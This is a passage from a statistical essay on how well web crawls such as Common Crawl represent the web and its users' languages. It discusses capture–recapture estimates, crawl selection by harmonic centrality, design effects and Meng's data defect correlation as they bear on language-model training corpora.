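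The prompt figures are the weakest in the table. Real people wrote these prompts, but *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) points out that each collection reflects who came to that service. The broadest evidence is from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which reports that more than half of active users on individual plans mainly use a language other than English, so the English share is below 50 percent. If it is 45 percent, the crawl has about 4 points too little English for ChatGPT's users, and if it is 35 percent, about 6 points too much. These are shares of users rather than requests, and some users send far more requests than others.

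Software also sends requests to language models. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a collection of prompts that programmers wrote into code, only 8.2 percent were entirely in languages other than English. Builders who count these prompts as requests will want much more English in a corpus than builders who count only what people type into a chatbot.

The crawl's figure for English is also uncertain, because it depends on how multilingual pages are counted. *M-GATE* gives each page one language, but Visokay and colleagues put 35.9 percent of the August 2026 pages in an English-only group and another 25.0 percent in a group with English and at least one other language, so about 61 percent contain some English. The figure of 18.5 percent for speakers includes people who also speak other languages, so 61 percent is arguably the fairer comparison. Using it nearly doubles the error, to 42 points.

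German and Japanese are more over-represented than English relative to their numbers of speakers. By the figures in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, English's share of crawled pages is 2.3 times its share of speakers, while the ratio is 3.6 for German, 3.7 for Japanese, 0.4 for Chinese and 0.2 for Arabic. This fits the World Bank's complaint about wealth better than a complaint about English alone.

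### The corpus as its own population

A builder who sets no target still gets one from the training procedure. Suppose a corpus contains 100 passages with the words "The capital of Australia is", of which 80 continue with "Canberra" and 20 with "Sydney". If the model gives "Canberra" the probability q and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss on the next word is:

loss = −0.8 × log(q) − 0.2 × log(1 − q)

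The loss is lowest where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.50. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 is more accurate about Australia, but its loss is 0.93. Training therefore favours the model that repeats the corpus's mistakes as often as they occur.

The same holds for any number of possible next tokens. If p is a token's share of the continuations in the corpus and q is the model's probability for it, then:

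average loss = −Σ p log(p) − Σ p log(q/p)

The first term depends only on the corpus. The second term, including its minus sign, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every token. So the best possible model gives each continuation the probability it has in the corpus.

These shares include the builder's weights. If the builder gives double weight to documents that mention Canberra, the ratio becomes 160 to 20 and the best q rises to 0.89. Mixture weights, filters and remaining duplicates all redefine the population that the model learns from.

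A standard view is that training estimates the distribution of the data, and *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) cites work that takes this view. Yang (2026), in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, adds that a model that cannot match the distribution exactly should approach the closest fit its design allows, given enough data and successful training. Yang wants to use models in place of human subjects and so has to assume, without support from the mathematics, that the training data represent the people being studied.

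If the corpus is its own population, it has no coverage error, selection error or nonresponse, because a page the crawler missed was never part of the population. A model's low loss, even on held-out documents, can't show that the corpus represents any other population. Developers later train models to give the answers they prefer, which can move the models' output away from the corpus's frequencies, but the target is then the developers' preferences.

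### Two meanings of "representative"

Eckman and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "representative", true proportions and equal numbers of each class. These meanings follow from different goals, since surveys are used to estimate a figure for a population, while machine learning is used to find a rule that works on new cases.

Survey statisticians also oversample, but they correct for it with weights, which people who train models usually don't do. Visokay and colleagues took pages from all of the roughly 900 best-connected domains in each crawl, because a simple random sample would have contained too few of them to study. When they estimated the share of AI text on the web, they weighted these domains back down to their true share of pages, which was 2.7 percent in August 2026.

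The case against leaving them in is that frequencies are part of what a model should know. Suppose that 1 percent of emails are fraudulent and that a certain phrase is nine times as common in fraudulent emails as in honest ones. A classifier trained on equal numbers of both will give an email with this phrase a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent. The true chance is:

(0.01 × 9) / (0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 1) = 8.3 percent

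Correcting the classifier afterwards requires knowing that 1 percent of emails are fraudulent, and estimating that percentage is a survey problem.

The case for oversampling is that a model has to handle each request separately. A pollster can tolerate a large error about a tiny group because it hardly moves the national average, but a model's good average performance doesn't help someone who speaks a small language. *Sunflower* (2025), a project on Ugandan languages, had much more text in some languages than in others, partly because some have many more speakers. A survey would preserve that difference, but the builders machine-translated English sentences into the languages with less text and trained on the results. They can also test the model in each language without knowing how many people speak it.

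I find...

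## Can the web be listed or counted?

To measure how well a corpus covers the open web, with the page as the unit, its builder needs a list of the web's pages, or at least a count of them. A survey institute without a list can make one, for example by sending staff through a district to write down every address. The nearest equivalent on the web is to follow links. The crawler already does that, so the new list would lack many of the pages that the crawler missed.

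### Why nobody has a list

The closest thing to an official list of the web contains domain names rather than pages. Every top-level domain, such as .com or .org, has a registry that keeps a zone file of the names registered under it. Researchers can request these files through a service run by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, but *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) notes that some registries don't take part and some requests fail. Sweden's registry publishes its list voluntarily and Switzerland's because of local regulations, according to *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022). For countries that keep their lists private, the study's team built part of its own list by crawling home pages and collecting domain names from the links. Even the available zone files miss some domains. *DarkDNS* (2024) used public logs of security certificates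 to find domains so short-lived that they never appeared in a daily zone file.

A domain name also doesn't show how many pages the domain has, which may be none or millions. Some owners publish sitemaps, but in the discussion that Behrendt started in 2022, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel wrote that sitemaps supplied addresses for about 12 million domains, while the crawler visited more than 30 million. Owners also may not keep their sitemaps up to date.

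Listing the pages of a single site can be an endless task. A calendar with a "next month" link has a new address for every month, and a shop may have one for every combination of colour, size and price. Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues (2022) describe *ClueWeb22*, a collection of 10 billion pages from a search engine's crawl. They report that the crawler had discovered far more Wikipedia addresses than official copies of Wikipedia have pages. Redirects, categories and pages for editors also have addresses, and ordinary articles are only a tiny fraction of the total. Pages that servers compose on request add to the problem. Henry Thompson told Behrendt that the text all servers send in a given period must be finite, but he saw no practical way to measure it.

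A crawler that only follows links can't log in or fill in a search form. Lawrence and Giles (1999) therefore limit their claims in *Searching the Web* to the "publicly indexable Web", which excludes pages behind forms and logins. Much of what people write in phone apps has no web address.

Some public pages have no links pointing to them, and a crawler finds these only if somebody supplies the address. In *Decoding the structure of the WWW*, Serrano, Maguitman and colleagues (2006) compared four crawls from 2001 to 2004. They measured the share of pages that lead to the web's well-connected centre through links but can't be reached from it. The share was 17 percent in one general crawl, 2 percent in another and 0.03 percent in a crawl of Italian sites. Serrano and colleagues think these differences probably come from the crawlers' strategies and starting points, which would mean that the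 measured share depends more on the crawler than on the web itself.

Any list would also go out of date quickly. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026) estimate in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* that about 27 percent of the addresses on German university websites disappear each year, so half are gone after 2.2 years. Common Crawl's main engineer told Baack that they lose faith in their own understanding of the web every year.

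### Missing pages and surplus pages

A crawler has its own frame, its database of known addresses. The frame's coverage errors are missing pages (undercoverage) and ineligible or repeated pages (overcoverage).

Pages without links and pages behind logins count as undercoverage if the target includes them. Everything that never went online also counts if the target is all human writing or the speakers of a language. For a language that people mostly speak and rarely write, this offline material is probably the largest loss, and a better crawler would not recover any of it.

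The institute could put limits on the true share in the French survey because it knew how many adults were missing. Nobody knows how much of the web a crawl misses. If it could miss nearly all of it, then a crawl in which 70 percent of pages have some property is compatible with almost any share on the whole web.

Overcoverage includes mirror sites, which copy another site under a different name, and addresses that differ only in a visitor's session number. It may also include spam. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawler can get stuck in a network of junk pages until 80 percent of the crawl comes from that network. Baack reports that spam is the only problem for which staff monitor the crawl by hand and intervene. In 2011 the organisation was still unsure whether to remove spam at all, because people who build spam filters need examples of it.

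### Counting pages like fish

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake without listing them. They catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count how many are marked. Paris, Paris and Baumann trace this method, called capture–recapture, to an 1896 paper by Petersen, who studied plaice in a Danish fjord, and a 1930 paper by Lincoln on waterfowl.

Let N be the unknown number of fish, n₁ the number marked, n₂ the size of the second catch and m the number of marked fish in it. If marked and unmarked fish are equally easy to catch, the marked share should be about the same in the second catch as in the lake:

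m / n₂ = n₁ / N, and therefore N = n₁n₂ / m

If researchers mark 1,000 fish and later find 100 marked fish in a catch of 500, they estimate the population at 5,000. On the web, two crawls or two search engines replace the two catches, and a page found in both counts as a recaptured fish. A smaller overlap gives a larger estimate of the web's size.

Lawrence and Giles applied this to search engines in December 1997. They sent 575 queries from employees of the NEC Research Institute to six engines and downloaded the results to check that each page still existed and contained the search words. They estimated the size of the web from the overlap between the two largest engines, HotBot and AltaVista. If HotBot had a third of the pages that AltaVista returned, for example, it would cover about a third of the web, and the web would be about three times the size of HotBot's index. They estimated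 that the indexable web had at least 320 million pages, of which HotBot covered 34 percent, AltaVista 28 percent and Lycos 3 percent.

A month earlier, Bharat and Broder (1998), in *A technique for measuring the relative size and overlap of public Web search engines*, had compared four engines using about 10,000 random queries. They picked a random page from the first 100 results of each query and searched the other engines for the page's rarest words to check whether they had indexed it. AltaVista had indexed about half of the pages drawn from each of the other three engines. Bharat and Broder inferred that AltaVista had indexed about half of the web and, since its index held about 100 million pages, that the web had at least 200 million. Of the pages in any of the four indexes, 1.4 percent were in all four.

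Both teams presented their totals as lower bounds, because search engines did not choose pages independently. Site owners submitted the same pages to several engines, and all the engines favoured popular pages with many links. This made the overlap, m, too large and the estimated total, N, too small. Lawrence and Giles used the two largest engines because those engines could include more unpopular pages, but their result was still an underestimate.

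### When some pages are easier to catch

Suppose the web has 10,000 pages. Every crawl catches 1,000 well-linked pages, and each of the other 9,000 has a one in ten chance of being caught. A crawl then contains 1,000 + 900 = 1,900 pages on average. Two such crawls share all the well-linked pages and one in a hundred of the others, which makes 1,000 + 90 = 1,090 pages. The estimate is:

1,900 × 1,900 / 1,090 ≈ 3,300

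This estimate is a third of the true number. Although the two crawlers work separately, the estimate is too low because the same pages are easy for both to find.

The size of the error follows from how much the pages' chances differ. If p is a page's chance of being caught, the average crawl contains N × mean(p) pages. Two crawls share N × mean(p²) pages, and mean(p²) equals mean(p)² plus the variance of p. Putting these into the formula gives:

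estimate ≈ N / (1 + variance of p / mean(p)²)

In the example, the pages' chances of being crawled have a mean of 0.19 and a variance of 0.0729, so the estimate is 10,000 divided by 3.02, or about 3,300. Such an estimate is right only if every page has the same chance. Pages with no chance of being crawled don't affect it. If the web had another 90,000 pages behind logins, both crawls, their overlap and the estimate would be the same.

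A statistical model can allow for unequal chances. Paris, Paris and Baumann report that in 2004 the statisticians Dobra and Fienberg applied such a model to Lawrence and Giles's data and estimated roughly 800 million pages, about 2.5 times Lawrence and Giles's own estimate. But the model has to assume how the chances vary among pages, including pages that no engine found.

### Drawing pages at random

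Only one of the two samples has to be random. Suppose we draw 1,900 of the 10,000 pages with equal chances and compare them with one of the biased crawls, which also has 1,900 pages. The random sample should include 19 percent of the crawl's pages, or 361, and 1,900 × 1,900 / 361 is 10,000. A random sample of web pages would therefore show how much of the web any crawl covers and what kinds of pages it misses.

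A researcher could try to draw such a sample by contacting random internet addresses (the numbers that identify machines). But many hosts can share one address, a large host can use several, and the researcher still has to pick a page from each machine reached.

Most attempts to sample web pages have used random walks, in which a program follows randomly chosen links from page to page. If links worked in both directions, its long-run chance of being on a page would be proportional to the page's number of links. A page with 20 links would get ten times as many visits as a page with two. Keeping each visit with a probability inversely proportional to the page's number of links would cancel the difference, just as survey statisticians weight people by the inverse of their inclusion probability.

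A web page doesn't list the pages that link to it, so Baykan, Henzinger and colleagues (2009), in *A Comparison of Techniques for Sampling Web Pages*, asked a search engine for up to ten pages linking to each page they visited. This made their sample depend on that engine's coverage. They ran the walk for 240 hours from Yahoo's home page, and it repeatedly got stuck on sites with many internal links and few links to other sites. One French shopping site made up between 19 and 33 percent of the samples, depending on which part of the walk they used and how they counted repeated visits. A version that added links from each page to itself, so that all pages had the same number of links, still took 7 to 29 percent of its pages from that site.

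Baykan and colleagues also tried a walk that sometimes jumps to a random domain it has already seen. This walk never got stuck, and its samples of about 10,000 pages came from about 9,500 hosts. However, it tends to visit pages with a high PageRank, a score that is high for pages with links from other high-scoring pages. An exact correction would require every page's PageRank, and hence a map of the whole web. Approximations based on the visited pages hardly helped. Pages averaged 58 outgoing links in the uncorrected sample and 59 and 60 in two corrected samples, while earlier work had put the web's average at about 10. They saw no obvious way to remove this bias.

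### Learning from repeated crawls

Paris, Paris and Baumann tried to estimate coverage from a single crawler's repeated visits. They imagine the web as an urn with a fixed number of pages. In each round the crawler draws a share c of them at random, which is its coverage. Between rounds, a share α of the pages survives and new pages replace the rest. A page from one crawl appears in another crawl Δt rounds later if it has survived and the crawler draws it again. The expected overlap, as a share of one crawl, is:

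g(Δt) = c · α^Δt

The logarithm of g falls in a straight line as the gap between crawls grows. Extending the line back to a gap of zero gives c, the overlap two independent samples would have if the crawler drew them at the same moment. Dividing the size of one crawl by c then gives the capture–recapture estimate of the total number of pages.

Paris, Paris and Baumann applied this method to 15 crawls of German university websites from 2013 to 2021, each of which stopped after about 100 million records. The model fit well, with an estimated coverage of 0.46 and an annual survival of 0.73. This means two crawls a year apart should share about 34 percent of their addresses, and the crawler could have reached roughly 217 million addresses. But the method has the same weakness as capture–recapture. If the crawler favours the same pages so regularly that every overlap is 20 percent too high, the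 fitted line stays just as straight, and the estimated coverage is also 20 percent too high. They therefore warn that their figure is not uniform coverage of all reachable addresses.

Four months later, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, all at Common Crawl, added a way to detect this problem. They use the discovery curve, the number of different addresses a crawler has found after each successive crawl. Let ρ(t) be the share of the urn's current pages that the crawler has already seen before crawl t. Then:

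ρ(t) = α · [ρ(t−1) + c · (1 − ρ(t−1))]

The expression in brackets adds the pages that the last crawl found for the first time to those seen earlier, and α removes the pages that have since disappeared. New pages make up 1 − ρ(t) of the next crawl. For example, with a coverage of 0.5 and a survival of 0.9 per round, the second crawl is 55 percent new and the third 35 percent. The share of new pages settles at 18 percent.

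If all pages are equally easy to catch, the overlaps and the discovery curve give the same c and α. In the example with 10,000 pages they disagree, even if no page ever disappears. The overlap between two crawls suggests a coverage of 0.57 and a web of 3,300 pages, so the discovery curve should level off near 3,300 within twelve crawls. It would actually reach about 7,500 by the twelfth. The overlap mostly reflects the 1,000 pages that every crawl catches, while the discovery curve keeps growing as crawls find more of the other 9,000.

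Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano found the same kind of disagreement when they analysed 51 Common Crawl releases from 2020 to 2025 by domain. They divided the urn into a core of domains that are in every crawl and a shell of domains that come and go. With a core of about 0.4 of all domains in the urn, the two measurements nearly agree. The remaining gap suggests that domains in the shell also differ in how likely a crawl is to include them. For the German universities, where they counted addresses instead of domains, the core was only about 0.06.

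The figure of 0.4 is approximate for another reason. In this model, the overlap between distant crawls falls towards a floor because every crawl contains the whole core. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano set this floor equal to the core's share of the urn. By their own definitions, it should equal the core's share of each crawl, which is larger because a crawl contains only part of the shell. In the 10,000-page example, the always-caught pages are 10 percent of the web but 53 percent of a crawl. If the floor is 0.4 and each crawl covers 0.78 of the shell, the core is about 0.34 of the urn.

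Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano report that Common Crawl covers 0.78 of the domains that its crawling policy keeps eligible, through rules such as a minimum score for how well other sites link to a domain. Missing a domain that never meets the minimum doesn't lower this figure, so it can't be read as coverage of the whole web. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* cites an estimate of 160 million registered names under .com alone, whereas Overwijk and colleagues counted 37.2 million domains with successfully fetched pages in Common Crawl's July 2022 release. Many registered names have no website, so the true gap is smaller than these numbers suggest. But a domain can count as covered even if the crawler has fetched only one of its pages.

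### Common Crawl and a search engine's crawl

Another way to judge a crawl is to compare it with a larger one. Overwijk and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, built ClueWeb22 by sampling 10 billion pages from a commercial search engine's crawl, which was on the scale of a trillion pages. They used a model trained on users' clicks to predict how likely each page was to satisfy someone searching the web, and sampled from the groups of pages that scored higher. They left out the group that searchers barely visit, although it contained most of the pages the crawler had discovered.

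They collected ClueWeb22 around February 2022 and compared it with Common Crawl's releases of July and August that year. The July release has 3.1 billion successfully fetched pages:

| Compared with the July release | Shared pages | Share of July's pages | Shared domains | Share of July's domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, August | 104 million | 3.4% | 31.5 million | 85% |
| ClueWeb22 | 444 million | 14% | 27.4 million | 74% |

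The two Common Crawl releases share most of their domains but few of their pages. Overwijk and colleagues conclude that each release is a sparse sample from a similar part of the web. The low page overlap is partly deliberate, because Common Crawl favors pages it hasn't fetched recently.

ClueWeb22 has 66 million domains, and Common Crawl's July release includes only 42 percent of them. Overwijk and colleagues argue that ClueWeb22 spreads its pages more widely, with 44 pages per domain against Common Crawl's 83, but the figure of 44 is for ClueWeb22's 2 billion most popular pages. The full 10 billion pages average about 152 per domain, so the full collection has more domains than Common Crawl and more pages from each.

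These counts also allow a test of capture–recapture. With the July release and ClueWeb22 as the two catches, the formula gives 3.1 billion × 10 billion / 444 million, or about 70 billion pages. Some pages must have disappeared between February and July, which reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. The estimate is still less than a tenth of the number of pages the search engine's crawler had already discovered. As in the example with 10,000 pages, both collections favour pages that are easy to find or popular, and ClueWeb22 excludes the least visited pages.

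ClueWeb22 can't serve as a list of the web either, because it samples pages according to the predicted clicks of one search engine's users. Overwijk and colleagues also checked the links on its 2 billion most popular pages, leaving out links in headers and footers and links within a site. They found that 76 percent led to pages outside the 10 billion in ClueWeb22.

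## How does a crawler choose pages, and does size make up for bias?

A crawler can't fetch every address it knows. According to Nagel's slides *Common Crawl* (2023), Common Crawl's database held roughly 25 billion addresses, of which the crawler tried 4 billion over two weeks and fetched 3 billion. The rules for picking those 4 billion can cause selection error, the error that comes from fetching some known pages and not others. A survey institute also leaves out most of its frame, but it knows each unit's chance of entering the sample.

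### From seeds to a fetch list

A crawl starts from seeds, a first set of addresses. From 2013 to 2016, Common Crawl relied mainly on donated lists, above all from the search engine blekko, which supplied rankings for 140 million sites. When the donations dwindled, the organisation began to find seeds itself. Before each crawl, Nagel's software added about 4 billion links sampled from the preceding crawl and another 4 billion from some 20 million sitemaps. A one-day exploratory crawl, starting from the home pages of 40 million hosts and domains, added 1.5 billion more.

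Common Crawl then ranks sites by the links between them, using a measure called harmonic centrality:

H(v) = Σ 1 / d(u, v)

Here d(u, v) is the fewest links one must follow to get from site u to site v, and the sum runs over all sites u other than v. A site adds zero to the sum if no chain of links leads from it to v.

Suppose the web consists of a newspaper, a university, a blog and a chess club. The newspaper and the university link to each other, the blog links to the newspaper, and the club links to the blog.

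| Site | Links needed to reach it | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | University 1, blog 1, club 2 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| University | Newspaper 1, blog 2, club 3 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 |
| Blog | Club 1 | 1 |
| Chess club | No links lead to it | 0 |

If the newspaper now links to the chess club, the club's score rises from 0 to 2, because the newspaper reaches it in one step and the university and the blog each reach it in two. The club overtakes the university even though its own pages haven't changed.

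PageRank, which Common Crawl used until 2012, instead gives a site a portion of the score of each site that links to it. Common Crawl considers harmonic centrality harder for spammers to inflate with artificial links. One reason is that a spammer's new domains add little compared with the scores of well-connected domains. In Common Crawl's graph from the crawls of June to August 2026, which has 119.7 million domains, a domain that 100 million others can reach in four links or fewer gets at least 25 million points from them. A spammer who links 1,000 new domains to a shop adds at most 1,000 points to the shop's score.

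Only links on pages that the crawler has fetched count towards the score. Nagel's team built each graph from three monthly crawls and used it to guide later ones, so a bias can reinforce itself. If the crawler has fetched few pages from some part of the web, the graph will include few of the links there, and the sites they point to will tend to score low and have few pages fetched in the next crawl too.

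The ranking determines how many addresses each domain can contribute. In 2022, a top domain could contribute up to 35 million, with at most 150,000 from any one host. A domain that ranked below 64 million or was new to the crawler was limited to 1,000 addresses from at most six subdomains. Common Crawl limited subdomains after October 2017, when the crawler fetched 56 million pages from a spam network, 1.5 percent of that crawl.

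Crawl budgets also leave out pages from large, legitimate sites. According to the mailing-list discussion *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, the December 2019 crawl had 128,000 addresses from the site of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, about a tenth of the number Google and Bing reported.

In the last step, the crawler picks individual addresses using a score, which Nagel described in reply to Thrush (2022) in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. The score starts from a page score, which depends on the domain's rank and on links. It rises with every day since the last fetch, and rises further if the crawler has never seen the page. It falls with every day since the address last turned up, and also if the page was missing or unchanged at the last visit. The software drops addresses below a threshold, then takes the rest in order of score until the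 host or domain reaches its limit.

This step is deterministic, so the same database would produce the same list. The software samples randomly earlier, when it selects which new links and sitemap entries to add to the database. Some pages score so high that they appear in almost every crawl, and Baack reports that about half of each crawl consists of addresses from previous crawls.

Nagel also lists the crawler's location and language preference as reasons why the crawl may contain too much English, but does not estimate how much they add. The crawler runs from a data centre in Northern Virginia and its requests give American English as the preferred language, so a site with several language versions may serve the English one. Nearby sites respond faster. In Nagel's measurements, 100 kibibytes took 0.65 seconds to arrive from .us sites and 1.84 seconds from .cn sites, which favours .us sites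 when time is short.

### Why weights can't undo the selection

Weighting pages by the inverse of their inclusion probability requires knowing that probability, and nobody knows it for a crawled page. It depends on the page's links, when the crawler last fetched it, how many other pages its host has, and which addresses happened to enter the database. It can also fall after a page is captured. Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler visits slowly changing pages less and less often, so a page may be missing from the latest crawl because an earlier one already has it.

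One could rerun the selection software thousands of times with fresh random numbers and count how often it selects each address. This would give rough selection probabilities for addresses that some run can reach. It would give no estimates for pages that no known site links to and no sitemap lists, which have zero probability of selection.

Weighting can't correct for pages that had no chance of selection. A page's weight is the inverse of its selection probability, which is undefined at zero, and the crawl contains no such pages to weight up. If 30 percent of the web's pages have no chance of selection, perfect weights give an unbiased estimate only for the other 70 percent, and the crawl contains no information about how the two groups differ.

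Calculating a margin of error also requires knowing the chance that any two given pages both enter the sample. Pages on the same host don't enter independently, because they share a domain rank and a limit on how many can be included.

In design-based inference, the standard method in survey statistics, all the randomness comes from the sampling design, so statisticians don't need to assume anything about the people they didn't interview. Drawing conclusions from a crawl requires an assumption about the pages it missed, for example that they resemble the fetched pages from the same host. That may be reasonable for a shop's product pages, but the crawl alone can't confirm it.

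Drawing a random sample of a crawl is easy. In *List of 1,000 websites* (2022), Hamilton asked Common Crawl's mailing list for addresses that represent the web evenly, and Nagel pointed to a database query that samples a crawl at random. Every page in the crawl then has a known chance of selection, so ordinary margins of error apply. Those margins measure uncertainty about the crawl and don't account for differences between the crawl and the web.

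### Does the crawler pick useful pages?

Crawlers can find pages by following links, but people who train models want useful text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a paper from Common Crawl, tests how well link-based crawling serves that goal. The paper defines quality as the score a classifier gives a page to predict how useful it will be for training, so an accurate, well-written page can still score badly.

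Ostendorff took 224 archive files from the crawl of February and March 2024, about a quarter of one percent of the total, and kept hosts with at least three documents. That left 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts. Ten classifiers scored every document, six for usefulness in pretraining and four for topics such as science or medicine. Ostendorff then divided the variance of the scores into a part between hosts and a part within them:

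between-host share = variance between hosts / (variance between hosts + variance within hosts)

The share would be 1 if all pages on a host had the same score, and 0 if knowing the host did not help predict a page's score. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.62 across the ten classifiers, so differences between hosts account for about half of the variation in page scores.

This suggests that choosing hosts well should help a crawler collect more high-scoring pages. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetches pages host by host and can fetch only a tenth of them. When it visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as it did in random order, depending on the classifier. An oracle, a hypothetical crawler given each host's share of high-scoring pages in advance, collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Ordering by centrality also narrowed the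 crawl to 223 top-level domains, compared with 422 for random order. Centrality's weak result is partly due to classifiers trained on English, which score pages in other languages erratically.

Choosing pages by popularity can work worse than choosing them at random. In Craw4LLM, an earlier simulation that went as far as training models, fetching the pages with the most incoming links yielded 69.5 percent of the oracle's performance, while fetching at random yielded 78.1 percent, according to Ostendorff.

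Sampling a few pages from each host works much better. Ostendorff's policy fetches three pages per host, scores them, then crawls the best-scoring hosts fully. The share of high-scoring pages among the three has a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share among the host's other pages (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation rises to 0.57 with five pages and levels off at around 15 to 20 pages. On small crawl budgets, this policy collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth, and on large budgets 1.7 times as many. Crawling central hosts more deeply barely helped.

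Ostendorff also checked how Common Crawl had divided its crawling among 5.65 million hosts. The fraction of a host's known addresses that the crawler fetched had a rank correlation of −0.08 with the host's share of high-quality pages. In six crawls from 2021 to 2024, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to −0.15. If anything, the least-crawled hosts scored best, with a median of 20 percent high-quality pages, compared with 4 percent for hosts where the crawler had fetched almost every known address.

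Ostendorff estimates from this that the 2024 crawl left 58 million high-quality pages unfetched at addresses it had already found, many of them on the sites of news publishers and scholarly archives. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, although the crawler had ranked the unfetched ones lower. Ostendorff attributes 62 percent of the missed pages to 369,534 "hidden gems", hosts with below-median coverage whose share of high-quality pages is in the top tenth. Some of these hosts probably qualify by chance, because small numbers of fetched pages produce extreme shares, whether high or low. For example, if the crawler has fetched two pages from a host and one is good, the host counts as 50 percent good.

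Common Crawl wants a broad sample of the web for many uses, so, as Ostendorff acknowledges, none of this makes its selection a mistake. The simulations reuse pages that the crawler had already fetched, so they can't show which new sites each policy would have discovered. A crawler that chose pages by classifier score would also turn a filter's biases into selection error, which changing the filter later couldn't undo.

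### What another page from the same host adds

If pages on a host resemble each other, the hundredth page adds little to what the first few show about the web. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one village to save on travel. They measure the loss of precision with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate under the sampling design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size.

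Suppose one draws hosts at random and takes m random pages from each. Let σ² be the variance of a score over all pages, and ρ the between-host share of that variance. The mean of one host's m pages has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m. If the pages were independent draws from the whole web, it would be σ²/m. Dividing the first by the second gives:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Ostendorff's results put ρ near 0.5 for classifier scores. With five pages per host, the design effect is then 3, so 5,000 pages from 1,000 hosts provide as much information as about 1,670 independent pages. With 44 pages per host, the design effect is 22.5, and 44,000 pages from the same hosts are equivalent to about 1,960 independent pages. Fetching nearly nine times as many pages therefore increases the effective sample size by only 17 percent. However many pages the crawler takes from each host, the effective sample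 size cannot exceed 2,000, the number of hosts divided by ρ.

Common Crawl counted 2.14 billion pages on 40.2 million hosts in its August 2026 crawl, or about 53 pages per host. The formula gives a design effect of 27, so the crawl is equivalent to a sample of 79 million independent pages.

That figure is generous, because the formula assumes equal numbers of pages from each host. If nine hosts have 5 pages each and a tenth has 395, the average is still 44, but most of the pages come from the large host. Replacing m with the host size averaged over pages rather than hosts (355 here) gives a design effect of about 178. The formula also assumes that ρ is the same for large and small hosts and for every characteristic measured. For the language of a page, ρ is probably much closer to 1, since most sites use only one or two languages.

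The assumption that hosts enter the crawl at random fails worst. The design effect measures only how much estimates vary from sample to sample, which is a minor problem for a crawl. With 79 million independent pages, the standard error of a share near 50 percent would be about 0.006 percentage points. The total error also includes bias from how the crawler chooses pages.

### Why half a population can be worth 400 people

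How much data does it take to outweigh a small bias? Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answers with an identity that holds for any dataset, random or not. Let a population have N members, each with a value G, such as 1 for an informal page and 0 for a formal one. Let R be 1 for members in the dataset and 0 for the others, and let f be the fraction in the dataset, which is the mean of R. The dataset's average is then mean(RG) / f. Subtracting the true average gives:

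error = [mean(RG) − f × mean(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. A covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), as for anything that is either 1 or 0. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G, and ρ now for the correlation between being in the dataset and having a high value, we get:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

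Meng calls this ρ the data defect correlation, and it is unrelated to the between-host share. The second factor shrinks as the dataset covers more of the population, and the third measures how much members differ. The derivation requires no assumption about randomness, but it does require the recorded values to be correct, so it does not cover measurement error.

We can check the formula with the survey of French adults, which 60 percent answered. Among those who answered, 70 percent were content to let websites keep their data, compared with 30 percent of those who did not answer. The correlation between answering and being content is 0.39. Multiplying it by √(0.4/0.6) and by the standard deviation, 0.498, gives 0.16, which matches the 16-point error found earlier.

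A simple random sample of n people from a large population has a mean squared error of σ²/n. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error shows what size of random sample would do as well as the biased dataset:

equivalent random sample = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If f is 0.5 and ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is 1/0.0025, or 400. This result doesn't depend on the population's size, so it applies equally to half the pages on the web and to half the American electorate, which was about 115 million people in 2016.

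| Fraction in the dataset | Equivalent sample if ρ = 0.05 | Equivalent sample if ρ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 404 |
| 10% | 44 | 4,444 |
| 50% | 400 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 3,600 | 360,000 |

A correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a small difference in which pages are fetched. Suppose half of the web's pages are informal, and a crawler fetches 52.5 percent of those and 47.5 percent of the formal ones. Then f is 0.5, ρ is 0.05, and the crawl is 52.5 percent informal, an error of 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 pages also has a standard error of 2.5 points.

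The same ρ means a much stronger preference when the crawl covers a small share of the web. At f = 1 percent, a ρ of 0.05 requires the crawler to fetch informal pages at about three times the rate of formal ones. If the crawler keeps its mild preference of 52.5 to 47.5, ρ is about 0.005, the error is still 2.5 points and the equivalent sample is still about 400. So a crawler that grows from 1 to 50 percent of the web without changing its relative preferences does not become more accurate on this measure.

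Real crawls may select pages differently as they grow. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and collect more junk. The larger crawl might resemble the web more closely, spam included, but be less useful to people who train models.

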